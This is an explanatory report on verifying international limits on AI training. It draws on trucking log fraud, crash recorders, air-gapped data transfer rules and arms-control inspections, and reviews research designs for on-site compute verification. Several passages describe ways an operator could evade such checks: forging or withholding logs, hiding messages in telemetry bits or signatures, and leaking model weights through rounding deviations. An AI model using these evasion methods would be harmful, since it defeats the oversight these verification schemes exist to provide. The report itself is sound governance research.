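On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 devices from its list of registered ELDs, and manufacturers withdrew another 12. Together these equal about 13% of the roughly 1,050 registered devices that FreightWaves' *79 ELDs revoked since January. 12 more just hit the list* (2026) had counted in May. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* describes the fraud that officials found. Drivers could phone a support line and have someone erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was still moving. Some providers compressed driving time by showing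 trucks traveling at up to 130 miles an hour. Others uploaded fake logs during a roadside inspection to cover for a driver who was over the limit on driving hours.

The fake uploads are the most relevant case for AI chips. The provider controlled the records until an official asked for them, and could change them even after the request. The web service would reject an unregistered device or a faulty file, but an invented log in the right format would presumably pass. A system that hands over logs only on request therefore needs a way to lock in their contents beforehand, such as daily hashes that an AI operator could send to a verifier. The ordinary readings in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence have a similar weakness.

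FMCSA had already tightened its checks on new devices, announcing what it called a complete overhaul in December 2025. According to CDLLife (2025), staff now verify the applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive and revoked devices. The comparison should make it harder to register a revoked device again under a new name, but it may not catch shared software. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) points out that many brands use the same underlying program, so a flaw can remain in registered devices after the agency has revoked others that have it.

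The overhaul did not add independent testing, which Canada already requires (Wiseman, 2025, *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*). The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, wants qualified outside organizations to certify devices. It also wants software to flag out-of-sequence file numbers and distances that no truck could have covered, and people to review the flagged records (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*). Such a check would probably have caught the trucks doing 130 miles an hour. In late November 2026, the agency was still expected to propose new rules and had not said whether manufacturers would continue to certify their own devices (Land Line, 2026, *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list*).

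The EU must approve a tachograph model before anyone can sell it. A certification body tests the model's security, a national authority tests whether it works as required, and a single laboratory tests whether it works with other tachographs and cards. The manufacturer must report any later change to the hardware or software. Approved workshops seal the device and its vulnerable connections, including the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox, and must replace a broken seal within seven days. To cheat, a European company would have to defeat a sealed device that signs its own data, whereas some American drivers only had to make a phone call, though this doesn't prove that European drivers cheat less.

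### Crash recorders

A crash recorder, or event data recorder, is usually part of the unit that controls a car's airbags. It constantly overwrites its memory with recent measurements such as speed, braking and steering. A sudden change in speed makes it save the last few seconds. If an airbag goes off, the recorder locks the data so a later event can't overwrite them. An investigator reads them through the car's diagnostic port, or directly from the airbag unit if the car is too badly damaged.

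The EU has required these recorders in all new cars since July 2024, under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. The driver can't switch them off. They must work as a closed loop, overwriting old data with new, and the data must be anonymous. The recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the car or its owner. Authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. An investigator at the scene already knows which car it is, so the anonymity mainly protects the owner once the data are in a research collection.

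Nearly all new car models in the United States have crash recorders, which the government regulates but doesn't require. Federal rules have long required the recorders to save five seconds of data from before a crash, and in December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds. Manufacturers must also make sure that a tool for reading the data can be bought, so that others can read it too.

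The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Others need the owner's or lessee's consent to access it, with exceptions that include court authorization, certain federal safety investigations, emergency medical care, and traffic research that doesn't identify the owner.

Anonymity would defeat the purpose of a usage log, because a verifier has to know which chip and operator a record belongs to. The ownership rule is easier to adapt, and would let an operator stop a chip vendor from passing on the readings, while a court could still order their release. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the data belong to the company that owns the chip or to the customer who rents it, and the American rule for leased cars favors the customer.

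The locking memory could also be useful. Fifty 16-byte readings a second come to about 69 megabytes a day, so a chip could hold the latest week of them in half a gigabyte, normally overwriting the oldest. If someone opened the enclosure or the link to the verifier failed, the chip would lock the previous week's readings and continue recording in other memory. The operator would then have a much shorter detailed history for a thief or a court to obtain, and the verifier would still get the week before the incident, which it would most want to see.

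### A tachograph for AI chips

Under the tachograph rules, companies download the records frequently, authorities receive a short remote message, and inspectors get full access during an inspection. AI regulators could arrange access to chip usage logs in the same way. The operator would download each chip's signed log on a fixed schedule and keep it for a year. It would probably do much of this anyway to find faults. The verifier would send requests at random times, each with a fresh random number, and the chips would answer with a signed status message. Inspectors would read the full logs only during visits, which they would make at random or in response to something in a message.

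Most items in the tachograph's message have a plausible equivalent:

| Tachograph | AI chip |
|---|---|
| Latest attempt to breach security | Latest failed attestation or opened enclosure |
| Longest power interruption | Longest gap in the log |
| Conflict between motion measurements | Power draw that doesn't fit the reported utilization |
| Driving without a valid card | Work for no registered customer |
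| Clock adjustments and calibration dates | Clock adjustments and firmware updates |
| Maximum driving time exceeded | Declared computing limit exceeded |

A message of twelve 16-byte items is 192 bytes. One message a day from every chip in the example cluster would total 19 megabytes before signatures, about 1/6,000 of the volume from sending readings every minute. The daily messages would also disclose much less. They could still reveal an outage, but not how busy the cluster was on an ordinary day.

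The three-hour deletion rule would not work well for AI chips. A roadside official can decide within minutes whether to stop a truck, but a verifier may see a problem only by comparing messages over several months, for example if the same few hundred chips repeatedly stop reporting at the same time. The limits on who may receive the data and how they may use it would be easier to carry over, and they address much of what a company would worry about.

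The ban on automatic penalties seems right for chips too, since a botched update can make a chip fail an attestation. But a truck has to stop when an official signals, so the check can begin at once, while inspectors might take days to reach a data center. The same ban would therefore leave an AI operator more time to finish whatever it was doing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Roadside officials need the message because far more trucks pass them than they could stop. The largest AI clusters are few enough that a verifier could visit every one regularly, so the messages would be more useful for choosing which chips to examine and when to visit early. They would also contain many false alarms. If each chip in the example cluster had one innocent interruption a year, about 270 chips would report one on an average day. A single warning for the whole site would always be on, so the verifier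 would have to look for unusual patterns.

Trucking also splits the record between the driver's card and the employer's vehicle unit, and either party may have reasons not to lie for the other. A lab that trains its own models on its own chips lacks this separation because it is in effect both driver and employer. Cloud computing is a closer match, since the cloud company could keep the chip's log and the customer could keep a signed copy of its own part. Falsifying the record would then require both to cooperate.

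Enforcement would also be harder for AI chips than for trucks. A driver still using one of the revoked ELDs on 12 January 2027 will have to stop driving, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). That is costly for a small company but has little effect on the economy. If a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), shutting down the example cluster would cost $4.8 million a day, and its operator could afford to fight the order in court. A government that relies on that operator for its own computing might hesitate to give the order.

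Truckers whose logging device is revoked have 60 days to replace it and can use paper logs in the meantime. AI chips have no equivalent of a paper log. If a regulator found a flaw in the logging firmware and gave operators 60 days to fix it, the example cluster would have time for two unrecorded runs of 10^26 operations. Inspectors would need another way to watch the cluster during the repair, such as their own power meters.

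Records of drivers' hours are also worth much less than records of AI training, and the required defenses reflect this. The EU's periodic security tests have to show that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit known weaknesses. A company with billions of dollars at stake could pay for much better attacks, so passing a test like the tachograph's would be a minimum for a chip.

Independent certification should be easier to organize for chips than for vehicle recorders. FMCSA has to supervise about a thousand devices, some of them made by one-person companies, according to FreightWaves. A handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, so a testing laboratory could examine every model and every firmware update. But a regulator that withdrew approval of NVIDIA's logging firmware would affect most of the world's AI computing at once.

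## Getting logs out of air-gapped and classified computing sites

Some AI chips can't upload their usage logs because they run behind an air gap, with no network connecting their site to the outside world. Militaries and intelligence agencies isolate computers this way so that intruders can't reach them over the internet and insiders can't send secrets out. Some companies do the same to protect industrial equipment.

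Air-gapped and classified sites cannot use ordinary continuous upload. Either someone carries the logs out, or the operator adds a narrow, controlled connection and gives up some of the site's isolation.

### Why a utilization figure can be secret

A competitor could use the readings to tell when a training run started, and a rival state could use them to tell when secret work began. If a military cluster reached full utilization two days after the rival tested a missile, the rival could guess that someone there was analyzing the test.

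The US National Security Agency (NSA) made a similar argument about its data center in Bluffdale, Utah. In 2014, when the Salt Lake Tribune was trying to get the city's records of the site's water use, the NSA objected that someone could use them to estimate the site's computing power. A state committee ordered the city to release the records anyway.

A year of log readings may reveal sensitive information even if a single reading is harmless. Executive Order 13526 (2009), on US classification, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something the separate facts don't. Classification under the order usually lasts ten years, and some information stays secret for 25 or more. Delaying the release of logs by 90 days might therefore satisfy a company worried about competitors, but it would do little for an intelligence agency.

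### Four routes out

Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, sets rules for moving data out of classified systems in *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026). A trustworthy source must review, authorize and digitally sign any data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system, and the organization's chief information security officer decides who counts as trustworthy. The agency's *Gateways* (2026) sets the rules for connections. The table applies these rules to usage logs, except in the last row. The delays are rough estimates.

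| Route | Delay | Main risk | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Days to weeks | Hidden data going out, malicious code coming in | An authorized reviewer, for every transfer |
| Data diode | Seconds, plus any review | Secrets in the outgoing data | An authorized reviewer for the data; evaluators for the device |
| Guarded gateway | Seconds to minutes | Hidden data in permitted messages, attacks through the return path | The national security agency, before construction |
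| Inspector reads a display or sealed recorder | Until the next visit | The inspector sees the site, and the display may be false | The host government |

**Removable media** means a drive or disc that someone carries out of the site. Staff check the files for classification markings, validate the reviewer's signature, search all text for keywords and quarantine anything that fails. They should record who authorized the transfer, what moved, when, why, how, and between which systems. For SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, someone must verify all of these records at least once a month.

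Storage media also have to be carried into the site, if only to update the logging software. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably entered an isolated plant on a USB drive. NVIDIA's *Downloading NMC Artifacts with nmc-airgap and Helper Scripts* describes a tool that recomputes the hashes of software carried into an air-gapped cluster and compares them with a list in the same bundle. This check detects damage in transit, but an attacker could defeat it by altering both the software and the list, unless something else protects the list.

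**A data diode** lets data pass in only one direction. A common design puts a light transmitter at one end of an optical fiber and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. A diode that sends data out of a secret site blocks intruders but does not stop secrets from leaving. The Australian Signals Directorate requires diodes on SECRET and TOP SECRET networks to pass a high assurance evaluation, its most demanding kind.

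A site that sends its logs through a data diode can't tell whether they arrived, because no acknowledgement can return. It would have to send each record several times in case a copy is lost, and number the records so that the verifier could spot a gap. Shavit's strict version of remote reporting, in which a chip waits for the server's reply, can't work over a diode.

**A guarded gateway**, or cross domain solution, connects networks of different classification and blocks all data except those that fit set rules. For usage logs, a rule might accept only messages of exactly twelve numbers, each within a fixed range. Australian organizations must consult the Australian Signals Directorate before building a gateway and follow its directions. The inward and outward paths must be separate, and staff must test the gateway at least every six months. For TOP SECRET networks, the directorate's assessors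 or their delegates review the gateway at least every two years.

In New Zealand, a log from a TOP SECRET cluster would have to pass through at least three gateways to reach the internet. The country's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, forbids sending data directly from a TOP SECRET network to any network below SECRET, or from a SECRET network to an unclassified one.

A gateway is the only one of the four routes that could support something close to ordinary two-way upload. Human review of every file would slow uploads, but the Australian Signals Directorate accepts authorized "people and systems" as trustworthy sources, which seems to allow software to approve routine messages.

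An inspector can copy a number from a screen without taking any equipment off the site. A 32-byte hash is 64 characters in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), so copying one by hand would take a few minutes. If the hash covered a month of readings, the operator could not change them later without creating a mismatch, and the readings could stay in a sealed recorder on site. But the operator could later refuse to open the recorder, as Iran did with the IAEA's recordings. The inspector also has to trust that the screen shows the recorder's real output.

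Sending data to a foreign verifier raises a further difficulty, however the data leaves the site. Australia marks some information for its own citizens only, and organizations must have procedures to keep it off unsuitable foreign systems. Even a technician who follows those procedures can't export a log with this marking unless the government first decides that the log doesn't need it.

### Secrets hidden in an ordinary log

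A reviewer can delete a project name from a log, but a disloyal insider might hide a message in the numbers. Suppose the example cluster, with 100,000 chips, reports each chip's power once a minute, and the insider controls the last binary digit of each reading. The log could then carry 12.5 kilobytes of hidden data a minute. Two terabytes of model weights would take about 300 years to smuggle out this way, but a one-megabyte document would take 80 minutes.

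Keyword searches would not find data that an insider had hidden in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that a gateway handling complex data can reduce such leaks but is unlikely to eliminate them. Coarser data leaves much less room to hide anything. If the site reported one rounded average an hour for the whole cluster, an insider could hide only a few bits in each report.

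Signatures and hashes are harder to check for hidden information because they look random. A reviewer can recompute a hash from the log, but usually can't recompute a signature without the chip's private key. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the digital signatures on the messages could secretly reveal which silos held missiles. Some signature methods close this channel by allowing only one valid signature for each message, so a classified site would have good reason to insist on one of them.

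### A month of logs from an isolated cluster

An isolated cluster of 1,000 H100s in 125 servers, running at 40% utilization, would need more than nine months to perform 10^25 operations, so a monthly log export would be frequent enough to catch a run of that size.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode for environments without network access. The operator sets a folder, a file format (CSV or JSON) and a duration. The agent then switches off the interface that other programs normally use to query it and writes its readings to files. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows the same process feeding both remote export and local files, so the files should hold much the same readings as an upload. The operator can choose which components to monitor, for example the GPUs' power and utilization but not the server's disks.

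At fifty readings a minute, the cluster produces about 35 gigabytes in 30 days if each reading takes 16 bytes, or perhaps 100 gigabytes if the readings are stored as text. Either amount fits easily on a portable drive. If the operator collects the data in separate one-day runs, each late restart leaves a gap in the log.

Under rules like Australia's, a reviewer would then search the files for server names, user names and anything else that doesn't belong. The reviewer signs the approved files, and a second person might copy them to the drive and record the transfer. A courier takes the drive to the verifier, who checks the signature and looks for missing servers. If the review takes three days and transport and checking take a day each, the verifier has a result five days after the month ends, when the oldest reading is 35 days old.

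The reviewer's signature protects the files only after the review. NVIDIA doesn't document any chip signature on the offline files, so a dishonest operator could edit the readings before the review. The verifier would have little more than the operator's word that the readings were accurate.

### Proving that an offline log is fresh and complete

With a live connection, the verifier notices when records stop. An offline log must itself contain evidence that nobody has removed records or handed over an old copy. A chip could provide this evidence by numbering its records and linking them with hashes.

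Let r_n be the chip's nth record. The chip computes

h_n = H(h_(n−1), n, r_n),

where H is the hash function and h_(n−1) is the result for the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If the operator deletes or changes one, the recomputed hashes no longer match from that point on.

Suppose the chip writes one record a minute and the verifier already holds the signed hash of record 43,200, the last of the first 30 days. At the next visit, the verifier receives records 43,201 to 86,400. It starts from the hash it holds, recomputes the hash for each new record in turn, and compares the last one with the hash the chip signed.

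The operator could still hand over only the records up to number 70,000, with a genuine signature from that time, and claim that the chip was off for the rest of the month. To prevent this, the inspector brings a random number (a nonce), as in attestation, and the chip signs it together with its latest record number and hash. The inspector can then tell from the signed record number how many records there should be.

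The record number has to come from a hardware counter that can only go up. Otherwise the operator could save the chip's storage before a forbidden run and restore it afterward. The inspector should also compare the chip's clock with a watch, because a chip that is off writes no records. The numbers would continue without a gap, and only the times would show how long the chip was off.

This check does not require bringing any media into the site, because a technician can type in the verifier's 64-character number. An inspector standing beside the server can demand an answer within minutes. If the verifier instead sent the number by letter and gave the site a week to answer, the operator could forward it to a chip in another building.

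The counter and the hashes cover one chip at a time, so the inspector still needs a list of serial numbers to check whether every chip has produced a log.

### What NVIDIA's tools provide

NVIDIA provides the challenge but documents neither a counter nor a chain of hashes for the offline files. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* describes a separate attestation program that takes a random number from the user, collects signed evidence from the GPU and saves it to a file. Checking the file later requires the same random number. The sample output comes from a Hopper chip, so the program seems to cover the H100s that Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest.

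Attestation also works for an isolated GPU, because the verifier can use a connected computer outside the site to compare the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's signed reference measurements. As with Fleet Intelligence's daily check, the evidence doesn't cover the telemetry.

An operator could use the existing program to partly connect the log files to the GPU's attestation. The operator would hash the inspector's random number together with the month's files and use the result as the random number for attestation. The signed evidence would then show that the files already existed in that form when the GPU signed. The operator could still have invented the readings, but could no longer change them after the visit.

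### License servers as a commercial precedent

NVIDIA already sells software to customers without internet access. Its vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a GPU, and each machine must obtain a license. For isolated sites, NVIDIA provides a license server that does not connect to the company. An administrator downloads a license file from NVIDIA's website and uploads it to the server by hand. Since version 3.4 of the license system, each file has been valid for three years after download.

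The machines inside the site check in far more often. In NVIDIA's example, a license lasts one day and a machine tries to renew it every 4.8 hours. If the connection fails, the machine has 19.2 hours to restore it before the license expires. An AI agreement could use the same two levels. Chips would report several times a day to a recorder inside the site, and the recorder would need new authorization from outside every few months.

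The license server also keeps a history of which machine held which license and when, and an administrator can export it as a CSV file. But the customer decides how long to keep the history, and the server deletes all of it if free disk space runs too low, to keep issuing licenses. A verifier would want the server to preserve the history even if it had to stop issuing licenses.

F5, which makes the web server software NGINX, went further. According to NGINX's *Add a license in a disconnected environment*, version R33 of the paid product stops processing traffic if it can't send usage data to F5 or to a local management program. NGINX's *Add a license (disconnected)* explains how an administrator downloads a usage report from that program, submits it to F5 from a connected computer, and uploads F5's acknowledgement to the program. This is much like Shavit's acknowledgement rule, except that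 a person carries the messages. The management program has needed no license since version 2.22, so these steps apply only to older versions of the program.

A military would probably refuse to let its computers shut down because a foreign acknowledgement hasn't arrived. An air-gapped commercial site has less reason to refuse, especially if it has a month or two to deliver each report.

### The military exemption in nuclear safeguards

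The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153 (1972), lets states keep some nuclear material away from inspectors. The agreement bans nuclear explosives but not every military use, and paragraph 14 allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military purpose. In practice, this mainly means fuel for submarine reactors.

The state must declare that it won't use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards don't apply, and that the activity doesn't break any promise to use the material only peacefully. The state and the IAEA then agree, as far as possible, on how long or in what circumstances safeguards won't apply. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Its consent covers timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Safeguards apply again as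 soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

No state had brought such an arrangement into force by the end of 2025. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, was negotiating one. Brazil was negotiating under a similar clause in its own agreement.

An AI agreement could copy the central idea by having the state disclose the number and type of exempt chips, but not what they compute. Returning the chips to inspection would be less useful than returning nuclear fuel, because the IAEA can measure the fuel and compare it with what left inspection.

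### Managed access and yes-or-no devices

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no general exemption for military sites. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, including a military base. The inspected state can protect secrets through managed access, under which it negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see. It may remove papers, cover equipment, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

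The convention's list of protective measures includes logging off computers and turning off data displays. Those measures make sense in a chemical inspection, but they would hide what an AI verifier came to see. The timetable is also too slow for the largest clusters. After the team reaches the country, the inspected state may take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site's perimeter. In that time Colossus 2 could complete two runs of 10^26 operations. No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2025.

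The IAEA's additional protocol also provides for managed access, as long as this does not prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear activity. The United States accepted the protocol with a national security exclusion that lets it keep inspectors away from activities, places and information of direct national security significance.

Yes-or-no devices reveal even less. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a method for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons without giving away the weapons' design. A detector would measure a sealed container, and electronics called an information barrier would hide the measurements. Inspectors would see only lights showing whether the container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The parties built and demonstrated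 prototypes but never put the method into routine use.

A sealed recorder in a secret data center could show an inspector, once a month, the kind of yes-or-no threshold report that a commercial operator might send every week. An inspector could remember twelve answers a year. As with the commercial reports, the verifier would have to trust the device that produced the answers.

### Missile-test recordings under START and New START

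During a missile test, onboard instruments measure things like acceleration and fuel use and radio the results to the ground. These recordings are among the more sensitive data a military produces, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1991 START treaty to exchange them. For nearly every test, each side had to broadcast all the measurements unencrypted, then hand over tapes and the information needed to interpret them. The data helped each side check that the other was keeping to limits on how much weight its missiles could carry.

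The broadcasts also let each side compare the tapes with what its own antennas had picked up. An isolated cluster makes no deliberate transmissions, so a verifier couldn't check an exported log this way. The nearest equivalent would be an independent measurement of the site's power or heat.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, required much less. Each party shared recordings from the same number of launches, up to five a year, and chose which of its own launches to include. The treaty didn't limit missile weight, so the recordings served more to promote general openness than to check compliance with any particular rule. Letting operators choose which logs to share wouldn't work for AI, because an operator could leave out the month of its forbidden run.

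Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing the recordings that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Whether secret sites should be exempt

Operators of secret sites argue that any regular outflow of data endangers them. The Australian Signals Directorate's warning about hidden data supports this argument, as does the fact that a rival would benefit from knowing when a military cluster is busy. Operators can also argue that a connection built to send twelve numbers a month will lead to demands for more data.

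Verifiers answer that an exempt site could host a run that the rule forbids. A state could also declare a commercial data center to be military shortly before an inspection.

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. According to its preamble, the act does cover systems that also have civilian uses or later move to civilian use. The EU had little choice about the exemption, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. The act mainly protects people who encounter AI on the market, so the exemption weakens it relatively little. In an agreement to limit large training runs, however, the same exemption would leave out the programs that rival states worry about most.

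Whether an exemption is tolerable depends mostly on its size. If each state could exempt 3,000 H100s in total, those chips would need 96 days to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, and more than two and a half years to perform 10^26. The verifier would need no logs from them. It could use factory and sales records to count the chips before they entered the exempt sites, and treat every chip it couldn't find elsewhere as part of the allowance. The operator would disclose the number of chips, which satellite images of the building and its power supply might partly reveal anyway.

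Militaries may well want far more than 3,000 chips. For larger secret sites, the sealed recorder that gives a yes-or-no answer each month seems the least intrusive way to detect a large run. It depends on a device that both sides trust, and nobody has yet built one for AI chips.

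## Checking records inside the data center under an agreement between rival states

Rival states could use a sealed recorder at both commercial and secret clusters. The detailed records would stay in the data center, where equipment that both sides accept would analyze them. Only a short result would leave, and the verifier could receive one every day.

### Too little information or too much

A state that limits its own AI training wants to see enough of its rival's data centers to know that the rival is doing the same. The rival worries that inspectors will take its models and methods along with the evidence. An agreement can fail if the verifier learns too little to rely on it or if the operator has to reveal too much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, citing research on arms control, notes that avoiding leaks that endanger a state's security has historically been politically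 crucial, while leaks of trade secrets have mattered less.

The conflict between transparency and security is hard to resolve for AI because the best evidence of what a cluster did is its model weights and data, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. Locations are easier to share; the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

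Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can check each other. The researchers describe one scheme that combines limited-purpose checking hardware in data centers with a mutually verified data center, which would analyze private data without disclosing them. They are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. Presumably, letting a rival examine a drone's software would help the rival defeat the drone.

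On-site analysis could also avoid relying on the monitored chips. Chinese and American verifiers have little reason to believe logs from firmware made by the other country's companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

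Cankaya recommends in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding circuits or changing its layout, which makes the sabotage nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya instead proposes that the two sides each use their own computers and compare the answers.

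### Fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves

In April 2026, Cankaya and four co-authors published a design for the recording half of such a system, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The design would put a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between a cluster and the outside world. Data centers often decrypt customers' traffic at the entrance before passing it to the chips, and the gateway would sit just behind that point so that it could read the contents.

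The gateway first removes places where a sender could hide a message. It replaces freely chosen numbers in each packet's header with random ones and forwards packets at fixed times. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the outcome.

The gateway then hashes the packets' contents and sends the verifier only the hashes, over a dedicated optical fiber. A splitter on the fiber gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own data and confirms that nothing else went out. The verifier keeps the hashes. The operator keeps the contents and a list of what went into each hash for as long as the agreement requires.

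Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word) of a model's reply to a customer. One reply has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier asks about that hash, the operator gives both prompts and both replies to a separate facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the original, the verifier can be fairly confident that the cluster did the work the operator claims.

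The gateway can't detect a training run that sends nothing out. The design is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving, not to prevent the work itself. After enough successful checks, the verifier could use compute accounting to rule out a large secret run, but this requires a good estimate of the cluster's total capacity. Power meters or recorders on the links between chips could help.

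### Three computers and one answer

The April design leaves out the facility that reruns the work. Cankaya's later working paper puts it inside the operator's data center, so that confidential data never leave, even in encrypted form. The facility would contain three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would use different hardware and software and connect to the outside only through the controlled links. Three server racks might be enough.

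The verifier uses a one-way link to send in the hashes it wants checked. The operator supplies the matching data, and all three clusters receive the same input. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the work and determines whether that work complied with the agreement. The agreement might, for example, forbid training on those chips or allow only approved models.

An answer leaves only if the clusters agree on it. If they find no problem, it might contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If they find one, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The operator's equipment retransmits the answer to remove any message hidden in its timing or in the light signal, and both sides see what was sent.

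Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complicated to secure fully. Cankaya would therefore use them only for the calculation and have a small, simple computer compare the result with the output the operator claimed. That computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised accelerator can't copy the expected answer and has to do the calculation.

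The verifier needs to check only a sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false, whatever the size of the cluster. If every record covers the same amount of work, a thousandth of the example cluster's monthly total is about 10^23 operations, roughly a third of GPT-3's training. The 3,000 hashes in the answer, at 32 bytes each, would take up 96 kilobytes. The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it, and it doesn't cover work that left no record.

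Cankaya's fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. The verifier's computers would then never handle the operator's data. In one published test, a single NVIDIA A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 A100s could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Larger models would take longer, and nobody has yet combined these proofs with exact reproduction of an accelerator's rounding errors.

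### Data rates, costs and the missing prototype

The April paper bases its figures on 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs, the size of the example cluster, each generating 2,000 tokens a second for customers. If every token travels in its own 200-byte packet, the cluster sends out 40 gigabytes a second, and the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper puts at under 1% of the cost of such a data center.

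Hashing every packet separately would give the verifier 200 petabytes of data a year, an average of 51 gigabits a second. That is over 4,000 times the data rate of collecting fifty readings per chip every minute. With one hash for every 100 packets, the total falls to 2 petabytes a year, or about half a gigabit a second. Larger groups also prevent the verifier from guessing a short reply by hashing likely phrases, but each check then requires rerunning more work. These estimates are deliberately high, and compression and fuller packets could cut storage by several orders of magnitude.

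*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits, more than the 320 gigabits a second the cluster would need. But the design has run only in a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, which is more than 8,000 times too slow. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. Nobody has yet combined these parts and let skilled attackers test the result.

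The co-authors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with little spent on parts. Equipping a real cluster would be a much larger job. Cankaya's design requirements are that deployment take weeks or months and that the equipment cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

The largest known gap is in the model's replies. Rounding differences make them hard to reproduce exactly, so a verifier may have to accept small deviations, and an operator could hide data in those deviations. The April paper estimates that, in the worst case, 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The proposed remedy is to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. The operator would have to record details such as the hardware model, the software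 version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction for a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator that is not yet efficient.

Training is harder to monitor than answering customers. Recorders around groups of a few hundred chips could monitor a model's replies, but a training run may span the whole cluster. The verifier would then need to either record traffic at a single boundary around the cluster or put recorders on the much faster links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

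### Six layers, inspections and preparation time

Mauricio Baker and four colleagues wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* as a working paper for RAND, a US research organization. They divide the available methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- recorders on the network links between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical signals, with reruns of some of the work
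- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

If one layer fails, another may still detect the violation. An operator that had to tamper with chips or sensors would also need help from people who might report it. GPT-4 has 287 listed contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's Gemini has 1,254. A state could still confine a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and developers will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

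Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to need relatively little preparation, but those that rely on equipment could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Fairly precise measurements might require a sensor on every data-center chip, which means making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be easier but less accurate.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart compare inspections with on-chip mechanisms. If the host let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. On-chip location checks would need no visits and could show a chip's general location without revealing exactly where it is, but they would require new chips or an added processor, and probably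 better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Besides locating chips and ruling out large training runs, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists certifying tests of AI models as a goal.

| Proposal | What leaves the site | What inspectors examine | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
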